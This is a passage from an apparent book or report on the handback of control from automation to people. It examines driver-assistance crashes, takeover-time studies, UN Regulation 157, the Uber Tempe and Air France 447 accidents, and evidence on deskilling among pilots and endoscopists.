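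Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways as long as they keep watching the road.

The first crash happened at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane, possibly because its driver was drunk. His blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. Police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver, who had been following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds before impact, a camera that tracks the driver's eyes recorded him looking at the screen for between 1 and 1.6 seconds at a time, and at the road in three glances that added up to at most 0.4 seconds.

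The second happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. NTSB attributes the crash to the Ford driver's impairment from alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by her phone. It also blames misuse of and overreliance on BlueCruise.

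In each case, a driver ahead had avoided the stationary car moments before. The San Antonio driver, whose car had no cruise control, recalled changing lanes faster than usual but without jerking the wheel. The Philadelphia driver swerved around the stopped cars, then lost control and hit a barrier. So a driver who was watching could avoid the obstacle, though not always safely.

The San Antonio crash is better evidence about the effect of automation. A drunk driver at 72 mph in a work zone might well have crashed an ordinary car. The San Antonio driver was apparently sober, and his licence record showed no earlier crashes or violations. The NTSB concluded that he was distracted because he relied too heavily on the system, although people also look at navigation screens in cars without automation. In WTOP News' *Systems that allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel* (2026), the engineering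 professor Missy Cummings says more generally that people who are allowed to take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off driving as well.

Neither car appears to have asked its driver to take over, so neither crash was a failed handback. Ford designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have only ever detected as stationary. Ford did this to reduce the risk of phantom braking, since signs and bridges can look like stopped cars to the sensors. Emergency braking is a separate system, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect that system to respond reliably to a stationary car at such speeds at night. In Philadelphia, the software requested a collision warning no more than 0.2 seconds before impact. In San Antonio, the module that would have recorded such a warning saved no data from the crash.

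The crashes do show how unprepared a standby human may be when the car needs one. If the cars had asked their drivers to take over, the San Antonio driver would have been looking at a screen, and the Philadelphia driver would have been drunk and probably on her phone. Both would then have needed time to respond, while their cars were covering more than 100 feet a second.

### What driver monitoring can establish

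The Fords did monitor the driver's attention, using a camera on the steering column that follows the eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds straight, the system gives a first alert, usually a chime with a message on the instrument panel. But any forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds resets the timer. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, look up for 0.2, and repeat indefinitely without an alert. Their eyes would be off the road 96 per cent of the time, and at 74.7 mph the car would travel more than 500 feet between glances.

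The San Antonio driver received alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. Throughout the last five seconds, the software classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. NTSB also found that he had put his hands on the wheel within two seconds both times the car prompted him to earlier in the trip. A driver can thus pass all of the car's checks while seeing very little of the road. The San Antonio driver later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", and he did not recall any alerts.

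The Philadelphia crash exposed another gap in Ford's monitoring, which could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held between the driver and the road. The driver in that crash could therefore have used her phone without setting off an alert. Ford also designed the system to detect only distraction, not drowsiness or intoxication.

Driver monitoring estimates *p*, the chance in the earlier formula that somebody will take over. BlueCruise's estimate was badly wrong in San Antonio, because where a driver looks for a fraction of a second is a poor measure of whether the driver has understood the traffic ahead. A wrong estimate may be worse than none, since it lets the system continue as though a competent driver were supervising it. The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitoring add up short distractions over a longer period, distinguish glances at the road from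 glances at a phone, and time its alerts to minimize how long the driver looks away from the road.

Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). That is compatible with NTSB's criticism of the design, because the system worked as Ford had built it to but depended on a driver who was not watching.

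Two crashes don't show that such drivers are common. Ford says customers have driven a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). Nobody can yet turn that into a reliable crash rate, because the count of crashes is incomplete. Ford had reported 35 incidents involving its driver-assistance systems to the federal regulator by the end of 2025, but it learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks late, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month late, from NTSB's investigators. NTSB cites a 2024 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of similar systems from other manufacturers, which found that Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. The institute concluded that partial automation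 is mainly a convenience.

Better monitoring would detect sooner that nobody is ready to take over, but the car would still need a safe way to respond. If a BlueCruise driver ignores every alert, the system brakes. It slows the car to about 6 mph if it can detect the lane lines and no vehicle is in front, and stops the car if it cannot detect the lines. On a highway, either response can leave the car stopped or nearly stopped in a traffic lane, much like the cars that the two Fords hit.

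## When the person has too little time

Even a driver who is sober, awake and willing to take over needs time to do it. Premise 3 of the handback argument is that the recipient can understand the situation and act before it is too late to change the outcome. The treasurer had thirty days to do this. A driver may have only a few seconds, and researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on what people can do in that time.

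### What has to fit into the time budget

When a car asks its driver to take over, the driver has to notice the request, understand what the traffic is doing, decide how to respond, and then steer or brake. If *B* is the time budget, the takeover comes soon enough only if

*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>understand</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub> ≤ *B*.

Adding up the time for each step slightly overstates the total, because a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking for the hazard. But a driver can't choose sensibly between braking and changing lane before finding out whether the next lane is clear.

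Drivers often have less time to take over than the quoted figure. Experimenters usually count the seconds until the car would hit the obstacle, but a driver who plans to stop has to start braking before then. At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres a second, so an obstacle seven seconds ahead is 253 metres away. Firm braking (0.7 *g*) stops the car in 95 metres, which leaves the driver about 4.4 seconds to start braking. Steering around the obstacle may allow longer.

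Having too little time lowers both *p* and *H* in the earlier formula, because some drivers take over too late and hurried drivers act on less information.

### How quickly drivers respond

The broadest evidence comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time ran from the request, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first intervention. The studies supplied 520 average times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

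Much of this range comes from how urgent the experimenters made the task. Drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while those with a 60-second countdown took nearly 20. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats first, so a long takeover time is not always a bad sign. A short one may come from a frightened driver who brakes or swerves too hard.

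Comparisons within a single study are better evidence about causes, because the experimenters changed one thing and held the rest constant. On average, drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 48 metres. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over. They were also about 1.4 seconds faster when the request included a sound than when it was purely visual, although few studies made that comparison.

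Treating the average of 2.72 seconds as the time a designer needs to allow would be a mistake, because many drivers take longer and the slowest are the most likely to crash. The average also excludes people who did not respond at all, and nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, where a slow response hurts nobody. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis cannot establish a safe time budget. Yet *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) cites an average of about 2.72 seconds as what researchers generally consider the minimum for a safe takeover.

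Takeover times in real cars can be shorter. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose drivers averaged between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. They were probably test drivers who expected trouble, so their times may be a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary owner who is reading would take over.

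Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers without an emergency. Their 26 participants used a driving simulator at the University of Southampton, sometimes watching the road and sometimes reading a newspaper. The simulated car travelled at 70 mph and requested a change of control at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). Drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control, and reading made their responses slower and more varied. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) urges designers to plan for the range of response times instead of the average.

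The slowest drivers might have hurried if the car had told them to. But the frequent requests kept everyone in practice, and somebody who had been reading for an hour might be even slower. The experiment shows that one fixed delay won't suit everybody, but not how long the slowest driver would take in an emergency.

Rare slow responses matter because a large fleet makes many requests. Suppose a fleet makes a million takeover requests a year, and drivers respond soon enough to 999 in every 1,000. A thousand responses are then late or missing, and in each case the car needs some other way to stay safe.

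### Hands return before control does

Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. Some count it as complete when the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate input, which they often define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition, partly because earlier experiments found that the time drivers need to get physically ready varies little between scenarios. Returning a hand to the wheel may be largely a reflex, which a chime can prompt without giving the driver any information about surrounding traffic, such as a motorcycle in the next lane.

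A person can make a deliberate input well before they have steady control. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) reported on 37 experienced drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The car drove itself along a motorway at up to 70 mph. Its automation switched off every six minutes on one drive, and on another whenever the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds or more.

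For about ten seconds after the switch-off, the drivers made few steering corrections. They then made many, and their position in the lane varied more. Their steering and lane position settled only after about 35 to 40 seconds. When the system had switched off because they looked away, their gaze also remained erratic for up to 40 seconds.

These drivers had a particularly poor handback. The thesis *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, which contains Eriksson's later work, notes that the Leeds car gave no advance request and suggests that this lack of information may have slowed the drivers down. The road was also easy, with gentle curves, and unsteady steering does not always lead to a crash. But a driver who is still settling down 30 seconds after taking over has little attention to spare for a second problem.

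A newer simulator study of 79 people points the same way, though this account of it comes secondhand from the software company TinyFish. Drivers who had been reading or watching video put their hands back on the wheel as quickly as those who had been watching the road, but then drifted 8 to 9 centimetres farther from the centre of the lane. That is a small error in a lane more than three metres wide, but a test that timed only their hands would not have detected it.

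The table converts these times into distances at 130 km/h. The experiments mostly used lower speeds, and people might respond differently at this one.

| Time | What the time represents | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | Average first intervention in the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined | 98 metres |
| 10 seconds | Shortest wait before a car stops itself for want of a response, under a UN regulation | 361 metres |
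| 25.7 seconds | Slowest return to manual driving in the Southampton experiment | 928 metres |
| 40 seconds | Steering has settled in the experiment by Merat and colleagues | 1.4 kilometres |

Liang and colleagues propose that cars allow for this slower recovery by adding a buffer to the driver's expected takeover time. They estimated the buffer from ten studies that had recommended a time budget, subtracting the typical takeover time from each recommendation. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds, so on this estimate the driver needs more than twice as long after the first input as before it.

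Even that may be too little time. According to their table, eight of the ten studies had not tried any budget longer than the one they recommended. Many had tested only seven or eight seconds. Seven seconds remains a common choice, and *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers’ Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* (2025) used it while acknowledging considerable debate about the best figure. Yet one of the early studies behind that choice found that drivers knew little about their surroundings after a seven-second warning.

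### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

The ten-second figure in the table comes from UN Regulation 157, which sets conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems. These systems drive a car along a motorway lane without needing the driver to watch the road. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The original text covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and a June 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

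When such a system reaches a situation it cannot handle, it issues a *transition demand*, a request that the driver take control within a set period. The car keeps driving in the meantime. According to UNECE, the UN commission that publishes the regulation, it also shuts off any built-in display that the driver is using for something else. The car has to make its warning more insistent within four seconds. A driver can override the system by steering. Taking hold of the wheel ends the automation only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, which helps distinguish a driver who is ready from one who is only holding the wheel.

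If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a halt, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. A car that holds its speed for the first ten seconds therefore covers about 520 metres between the demand and the stop.

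The ten seconds differ from the time budgets discussed so far because running out of time does not mean a crash. If the driver has not taken over when they end, the regulation has the car begin the minimal risk manoeuvre, which is safer than carrying on. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without relying on the driver, and after a severe failure it begins the manoeuvre at once.

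Ten seconds is enough time for many drivers to take over, but too short for some. It is well above the average time to a first intervention, but less than half the longest time in the Southampton experiment and far below the 35 to 40 seconds that steering took to settle in Leeds. The rule about displays also leaves a gap, because the car can darken its own screen but not the phone in the driver's hand. Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device was one of the largest causes of delay. If nobody responds, the car may stop in a traffic lane, with the same dangers as in the freeway example. The 2022 amendment added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres, which may help cars that can reach a safer place to stop.

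The UN rules on automated driving systems approved in June 2026 cover more than lane-keeping. Regulation 157 was approved in June 2020 and took effect about seven months later, in January 2021. On the same timetable, the new regulation would take effect in early 2027. Countries that apply it would still have to approve particular vehicles under it. Regulation 157 remains in force.

### The test car in Tempe

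Regulation 157 makes the car responsible for emergencies. Uber gave that responsibility to a single operator behind the wheel of a test car, who was supposed to watch the road and intervene if the automation made a mistake. The car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash reconstructs the last seconds before impact.

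The table gives the main steps. Its last column is a rough calculation rather than an NTSB finding, and assumes firm braking on a dry road with Herzberg still in the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | Time left to begin braking and stop short of her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | About 4 seconds |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle that was not moving | About 1 second |
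| 1.2 | Recognised a likely collision and began a one-second delay | None |
| 0.2 | Began to slow the car gradually and sounded an alert | None |

The software had detected Herzberg in good time but did not work out that she was crossing. It kept changing its classification of her, and with each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Uber had also not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk.

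Uber built in the one-second delay, which it called *action suppression*, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard without emergency braking, and the operator was supposed to step in if necessary. But the software did not alert her. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking for whenever Uber's software was driving.

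The operator had been looking down, and the NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her. She looked up about a second before impact. She took hold of the wheel and steered 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Prosecutors later charged her over the death.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact. The operator's failure to watch the road mattered, as it did for the BlueCruise drivers. But watching was the only way she could have learned of the danger in time. When she looked up, she steered within about a second, which was faster than the average takeover in most experiments but still too late.

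An alert at the first detection would have left her about four seconds to start braking, which is longer than an average takeover. But the software did not yet have good evidence that the object was a danger, and an operator who hears a chime for every uncertain object will soon learn to ignore it. The delay at 1.2 seconds is harder to defend. A needless chime does much less harm than needless emergency braking, so Uber could have sounded the alert at once while it held back the brakes. By then, neither the alert nor the brakes would have stopped the car in time, though earlier braking could have reduced the impact. Uber later removed the delay, so that its cars would brake hard even when they could no longer prevent a collision.

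### Control returned in the last second

A system can also hand back control too late for the person to make much use of it. In June 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration summarised 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. At 65 mph, a car covers at most 95 feet in that time. Few drivers could understand the scene and respond so quickly, and those who did would still not have had room to stop.

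The regulator's summary does not show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off before crashes so that the company could blame the driver, though the finding has added to suspicion that it did. Automation may switch off because it has only then detected a problem, or because the driver has braked or steered. A last-second switch-off also would not remove a crash from the official count, because of the 30-second reporting rule.

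The drivers had more warning than the moment of disengagement suggests. Where the regulator had video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds. In the 11 crashes for which it had detailed data, the cars had recorded hands on the wheel, but no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Drivers using Autopilot were not supposed to wait for a request to take over, and hands on the wheel were a very poor indication of whether they were watching the road.

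Cars other than Teslas also make late requests. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests of two cars that asked the driver to take over only when they were about to leave their lane. In scenarios beyond their abilities, one gave an average of 0.56 seconds' notice and the other gave 0.47. Only the fastest drivers in any experiment take over in close to that time, and they generally knew that a test was under way.

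Pilots have faced the same problem. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* describes Comair Flight 3272, which crashed on its way to Detroit in January 1997. Ice had built up on the wings, and during a left turn the aircraft began to roll too far. The autopilot turned the control wheel to the right but could not stop the roll. No alarm sounded when the bank passed 25 degrees, the steepest the autopilot would command. At 45 degrees, the autopilot disconnected and several warnings went off at once.

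The pilots turned the wheel to the right within a second. In less than two seconds the aircraft rolled from 45 degrees to about 140, most of the way upside down. All 29 people on board died. The pilots could hardly have responded faster, and even with more notice they might still have crashed because of the ice. But the autopilot had been struggling for at least ten seconds before it handed back control, and the crew had no clear sign of it. They could have used that time to gain speed and abandon the turn.

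### Asking earlier

The simplest remedy is an earlier request, which is possible for many handbacks. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* notes that experiments have given drivers at most 12 seconds' notice of missing lane markings, roadworks and merging lanes, although satellite positioning and online maps can predict many of these much sooner. Similarly, a car that will reach the end of its approved route in two minutes can warn the driver then instead of waiting until the last ten seconds.

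Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes get worse again when drivers get much more warning than they need, partly because drivers who see nothing wrong may take the request to take over for a false alarm. The evidence for an upper limit is thin. One experiment in their review found ten seconds acceptable, while in another older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. A message that gives the reason and the time remaining might prevent some of the confusion.

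They would rather have the car adjust the time budget to the driver and the traffic. It would use its sensors to predict how long the driver needs to take over, add a buffer, and issue the request that far in advance. That could help a driver who is holding a phone, if the car detects the phone. The approach requires driver monitoring that works better than it did in the two BlueCruise crashes, and a car that can predict when it will reach its limits.

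Some hazards appear too suddenly for a person to take over. If someone steps into the road two seconds ahead of a car, the car has to brake without waiting for the driver. Once it has stopped, the driver may have time to decide what to do next.

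## When the person is out of practice

Extra time only helps a recipient who knows how to use it. Premise 4 of the handback argument is that the recipient is competent to make the decision and carry it out. Even after thirty days, the treasurer's replacement, who had only ever watched the software pay invoices, might not know how to check one. People can also lose a skill because automation usually does the task for them, which is known as *deskilling*.

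### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of this problem, Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people, so operators spend most of their time watching. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and a formerly experienced operator may become an inexperienced one. When the automation hands back control, something has probably gone wrong with the process, and controlling it will take unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than average despite having had less practice.

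Bainbridge discussed operators' manual and mental skills. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output with few adjustments. An inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly, which makes it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the operator is controlling it badly. Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge, which people recall more easily if they use it often. It also takes an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build that picture. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

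A recipient may therefore do badly both because the cases are harder and because they have had less practice. In an invented example, a person handles 1,000 cases a year and gets 99 per cent of the 950 ordinary ones right but only 80 per cent of the 50 hard ones, which is about 98 per cent overall. If a machine takes over the ordinary cases, the person will score 80 per cent even if their skill is unchanged, and may score less without the practice those cases gave them. A designer who sets *H* in the earlier formula at 98 per cent, because people used to score that overall, would overestimate their accuracy on the hard cases even before any deskilling.

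Bainbridge supported this argument with earlier research, but she did not measure how quickly skills fade or how often takeovers fail. She also reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

### Air France Flight 447

The best-known case of a failed takeover is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. This account follows *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority. The BEA reconstructed what happened from the flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the seabed two years after the crash. The BEA does not apportion blame, and its work was separate from the manslaughter case that led to a judgment in 2026.

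Shortly after 2 a.m. UTC, the captain left the cockpit for a scheduled rest. Two copilots remained. The one flying had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, and the other had 4,479. They were cruising at about 35,000 feet, at night, near the top of a slightly turbulent cloud layer.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, as Airbus had designed it to do when the computers received inconsistent airspeeds. Ice crystals had probably blocked the *Pitot probes*, small tubes facing into the airflow that the aircraft used to measure its airspeed. The automatic control of engine thrust disconnected a few seconds later.

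The pilots also lost their protection against stalling. A wing *stalls*, losing lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The A330's computers normally prevent the pilot from commanding a stall, but without reliable airspeed readings they switched to a mode called *alternate law*, in which the aircraft only warns of one.

The copilot who was flying announced that he had the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he responded by moving his sidestick rapidly from side to side, almost to its limits. He also raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft began to climb. A stall warning sounded briefly. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague said that they had lost the speeds.

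Neither of them called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, in which pilots turn off the remaining automatic aids and set a known combination of pitch and thrust. This keeps the aircraft flying safely whatever the speed display shows, and the pilots can then look up more exact settings. The other copilot read out warning messages instead. He noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The copilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb.

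The stall warning sounded again 46 seconds after the disconnection, and this time it continued for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it. The copilot who was flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up, although only lowering it would have kept the aircraft flying. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, with its nose still up and an angle of attack of more than 40 degrees. It remained stalled until it hit the Atlantic at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

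The crew had more time than the drivers in the previous section, and the original fault was brief. The speed on the left-hand display was correct again after 29 seconds, before the long stall warning began. When the BEA simulated the first 50 seconds without any input from the pilot flying, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. If he had done nothing except level the wings, he would have had time to work out what was wrong.

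### Lost skill, missing training and confusing displays

The pilots in this crash may never have learned the skill they needed, so the crash is weaker evidence than it seems that automation had made them forget how to fly.

Both copilots had practised the unreliable-airspeed procedure in a simulator within the previous six months. But the exercise was at low altitude and produced none of the failure messages that filled the screen on Flight 447. Air France pilots told the BEA that it involved little or no surprise. The BEA's earlier summary of its findings, *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), reports that neither copilot had been trained to follow this procedure or fly manually at high altitude. They had also practised stalls at low altitude, while first qualifying to fly a smaller Airbus, and Air France did not repeat those exercises in its regular refresher training.

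Airbus's training manual stated that the aircraft's protections made it unnecessary to train pilots to recover from unusual attitudes. Automation had removed the apparent reason to teach the skill. A pilot who has never practised recovering from a stall at high altitude has a different problem from one whose skill has faded.

Some deskilling is still plausible. The BEA points out that pilots learn the principles of stall recovery in their first few hours of basic training. The copilot who was flying also held a glider licence, and glider training normally covers stalls. He had flown for 61 hours in the previous 30 days but made only two take-offs and one landing, so he had probably spent very little of that time flying by hand. But nobody had measured his ability when he was in better practice, so we can't tell how much he had lost.

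The cockpit displays made the problem harder to diagnose. The central warning screen listed failed systems but did not show that the airspeed readings were unreliable. It gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which may have encouraged the copilot flying to think the aircraft was going too fast, an impression he later said he had. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot which way to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times, and it indicated a climb as the long stall warning began. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, so the pilots may not have taken in the stall warning.

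The stall warning later became misleading. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, and without those readings the warning stopped, even though the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the copilot who was flying lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed, as though he had done something wrong. No display showed the pilots the angle of attack directly.

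The BEA also attributes part of the response to *startle*, an abrupt physical and emotional reaction to a sudden event. Startle can explain why the copilot's first sidestick movements were so large, but it doesn't explain as well why he kept pulling the nose up. The BEA offers several possible reasons for that without choosing between them. For example, he may have been concentrating on the roll or acting on his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud. Well-practised pilots can be startled too, so a poor first reaction is weak evidence of deskilling.

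Premise 4 failed whatever the mixture of causes, though the remedy depends on them. Regular practice restores a faded skill, but it won't help a pilot who practises the wrong exercise or whose instruments point to the wrong diagnosis.

### The crews who recovered

Other crews had faced much the same handback and survived. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which an A330 or the similar A340 lost reliable airspeed in cruise, and the autopilot disconnected in all of them. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe flight limits, and every crew eventually regained use of the autopilot. Most changes in altitude were no more than about 1,000 feet, although five crews descended deliberately after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet. In one case the speed readings were continuously wrong for three minutes and 20 seconds.

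These 13 crews succeeded, but the BEA found no sign that any of them had applied the procedure. Most gave priority to flying the aircraft, either by keeping its attitude steady or by descending to gain a margin of safety. Four did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. The stall warning sounded in nine of the cases. In a partly overlapping set of 17 events, many crews said that the warning had surprised them and seemed inconsistent with the situation.

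A flight can end well even when the pilots handle the aircraft badly. In November 2003 a TAM A330 lost reliable airspeed readings at 36,000 feet, and both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as his sidestick would go. They then reacted to stall warnings by pushing the nose down hard. Over four minutes the forces on the aircraft ranged from almost twice normal gravity to slightly below zero, which is enough to lift anyone without a seat belt off their seat. The aircraft's altitude still varied by less than 600 feet, and the crew survived.

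Accident records alone make takeovers look much less successful than they are. A crash leads to a long public report, while a crew that takes over and holds the aircraft steady for a minute may leave only an entry in the airline's files. Pilots also take over from the autopilot before most ordinary landings, usually with plenty of notice and working instruments, and nobody investigates those handbacks. Crash reports are therefore useful for studying how takeovers fail, but not for estimating how often they do.

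The 13 successes don't give a reliable rate either, because the BEA selected cases for which it had a report from the crew, which excludes crashes that killed the crew. A slightly better estimate comes from Airbus, which learned of 16 incidents between February 2005 and March 2009 in which water or ice had possibly blocked at least two probes in cruise. None was a crash, so adding Flight 447 gives one crash in 17 known cases, or about 6 per cent. The true rate is probably lower, because airlines are unlikely to have reported every incident, and one crash is too few for a precise estimate.

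A success rate of 94 per cent would still be poor for an airliner. Nine of the 16 incidents occurred in 2008. If that pace had continued and 6 per cent of such incidents had ended in a crash, an A330 or A340 would have crashed about every two years from this cause alone.

Before the accident, Airbus had rated a sudden loss of several speed readings as "major", the second-lowest of four levels of severity. It based the rating on there being a training programme for the procedure. The European regulator confirmed the rating two months before the crash. In effect, both treated premise 4 as part of the aircraft's safety case. The earlier incidents gave some reason for confidence in the crews, but not for assuming that they would use the procedure.

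### Which skills fade

Experiments can test competence more directly, because researchers can give everyone the same problem. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers turned off different parts of the automation and recorded errors that would matter on a real flight, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

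The pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well. During the arrival, they strayed from their altitude in 5 of 48 assignments when they flew without the autopilot or the flight director, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 completed the exercise without an error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. All 16 had learned this kind of navigation thoroughly early in their careers, but none still practised it.

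One test resembled Flight 447. The researchers blocked the simulated speed sensors, so every airspeed display was inaccurate. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 15 eventually diagnosed the problem. But 15 also followed the false reading until the aircraft came close enough to a stall to set off the *stick shaker*, which warns the pilot by vibrating the control column. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Unlike the copilot on Flight 447, most responded to the first warning by lowering the nose.

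Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight had more trouble with the airspeed failure and made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that people who stop following what the automation does lose the ability to do it themselves. That is plausible, but 16 volunteers are too few to establish it, and some people may be both less attentive and worse at diagnosis. The study also had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it shows that they performed poorly, but not that they had got worse. The test may have been harder than a real flight in one respect, because the researchers told the copilot not to offer advice or point out problems.

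In an older experiment recounted by Casner and colleagues, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months, and tested them again. Their control of the aircraft had held up well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly. These pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas an airline pilot who uses automation still sees the task performed every day.

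Hand-flying skill may be less durable than these small studies suggest. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly a simulated approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did. The study compared different pilots at one time, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is what we would expect if the skill depends on practice.

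Outside aviation, the most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent (of 795 patients) to 22.4 per cent (of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

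A fall of that size would matter to patients if deskilling caused it. But the study was observational and compared two periods, and other things changed between them. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients in the second period, less than they had found without it in the first. Since this kind of AI usually raises detection rates, a difference in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, though doctors might come to rely on the highlighting and search less carefully well before they lose the underlying skill.

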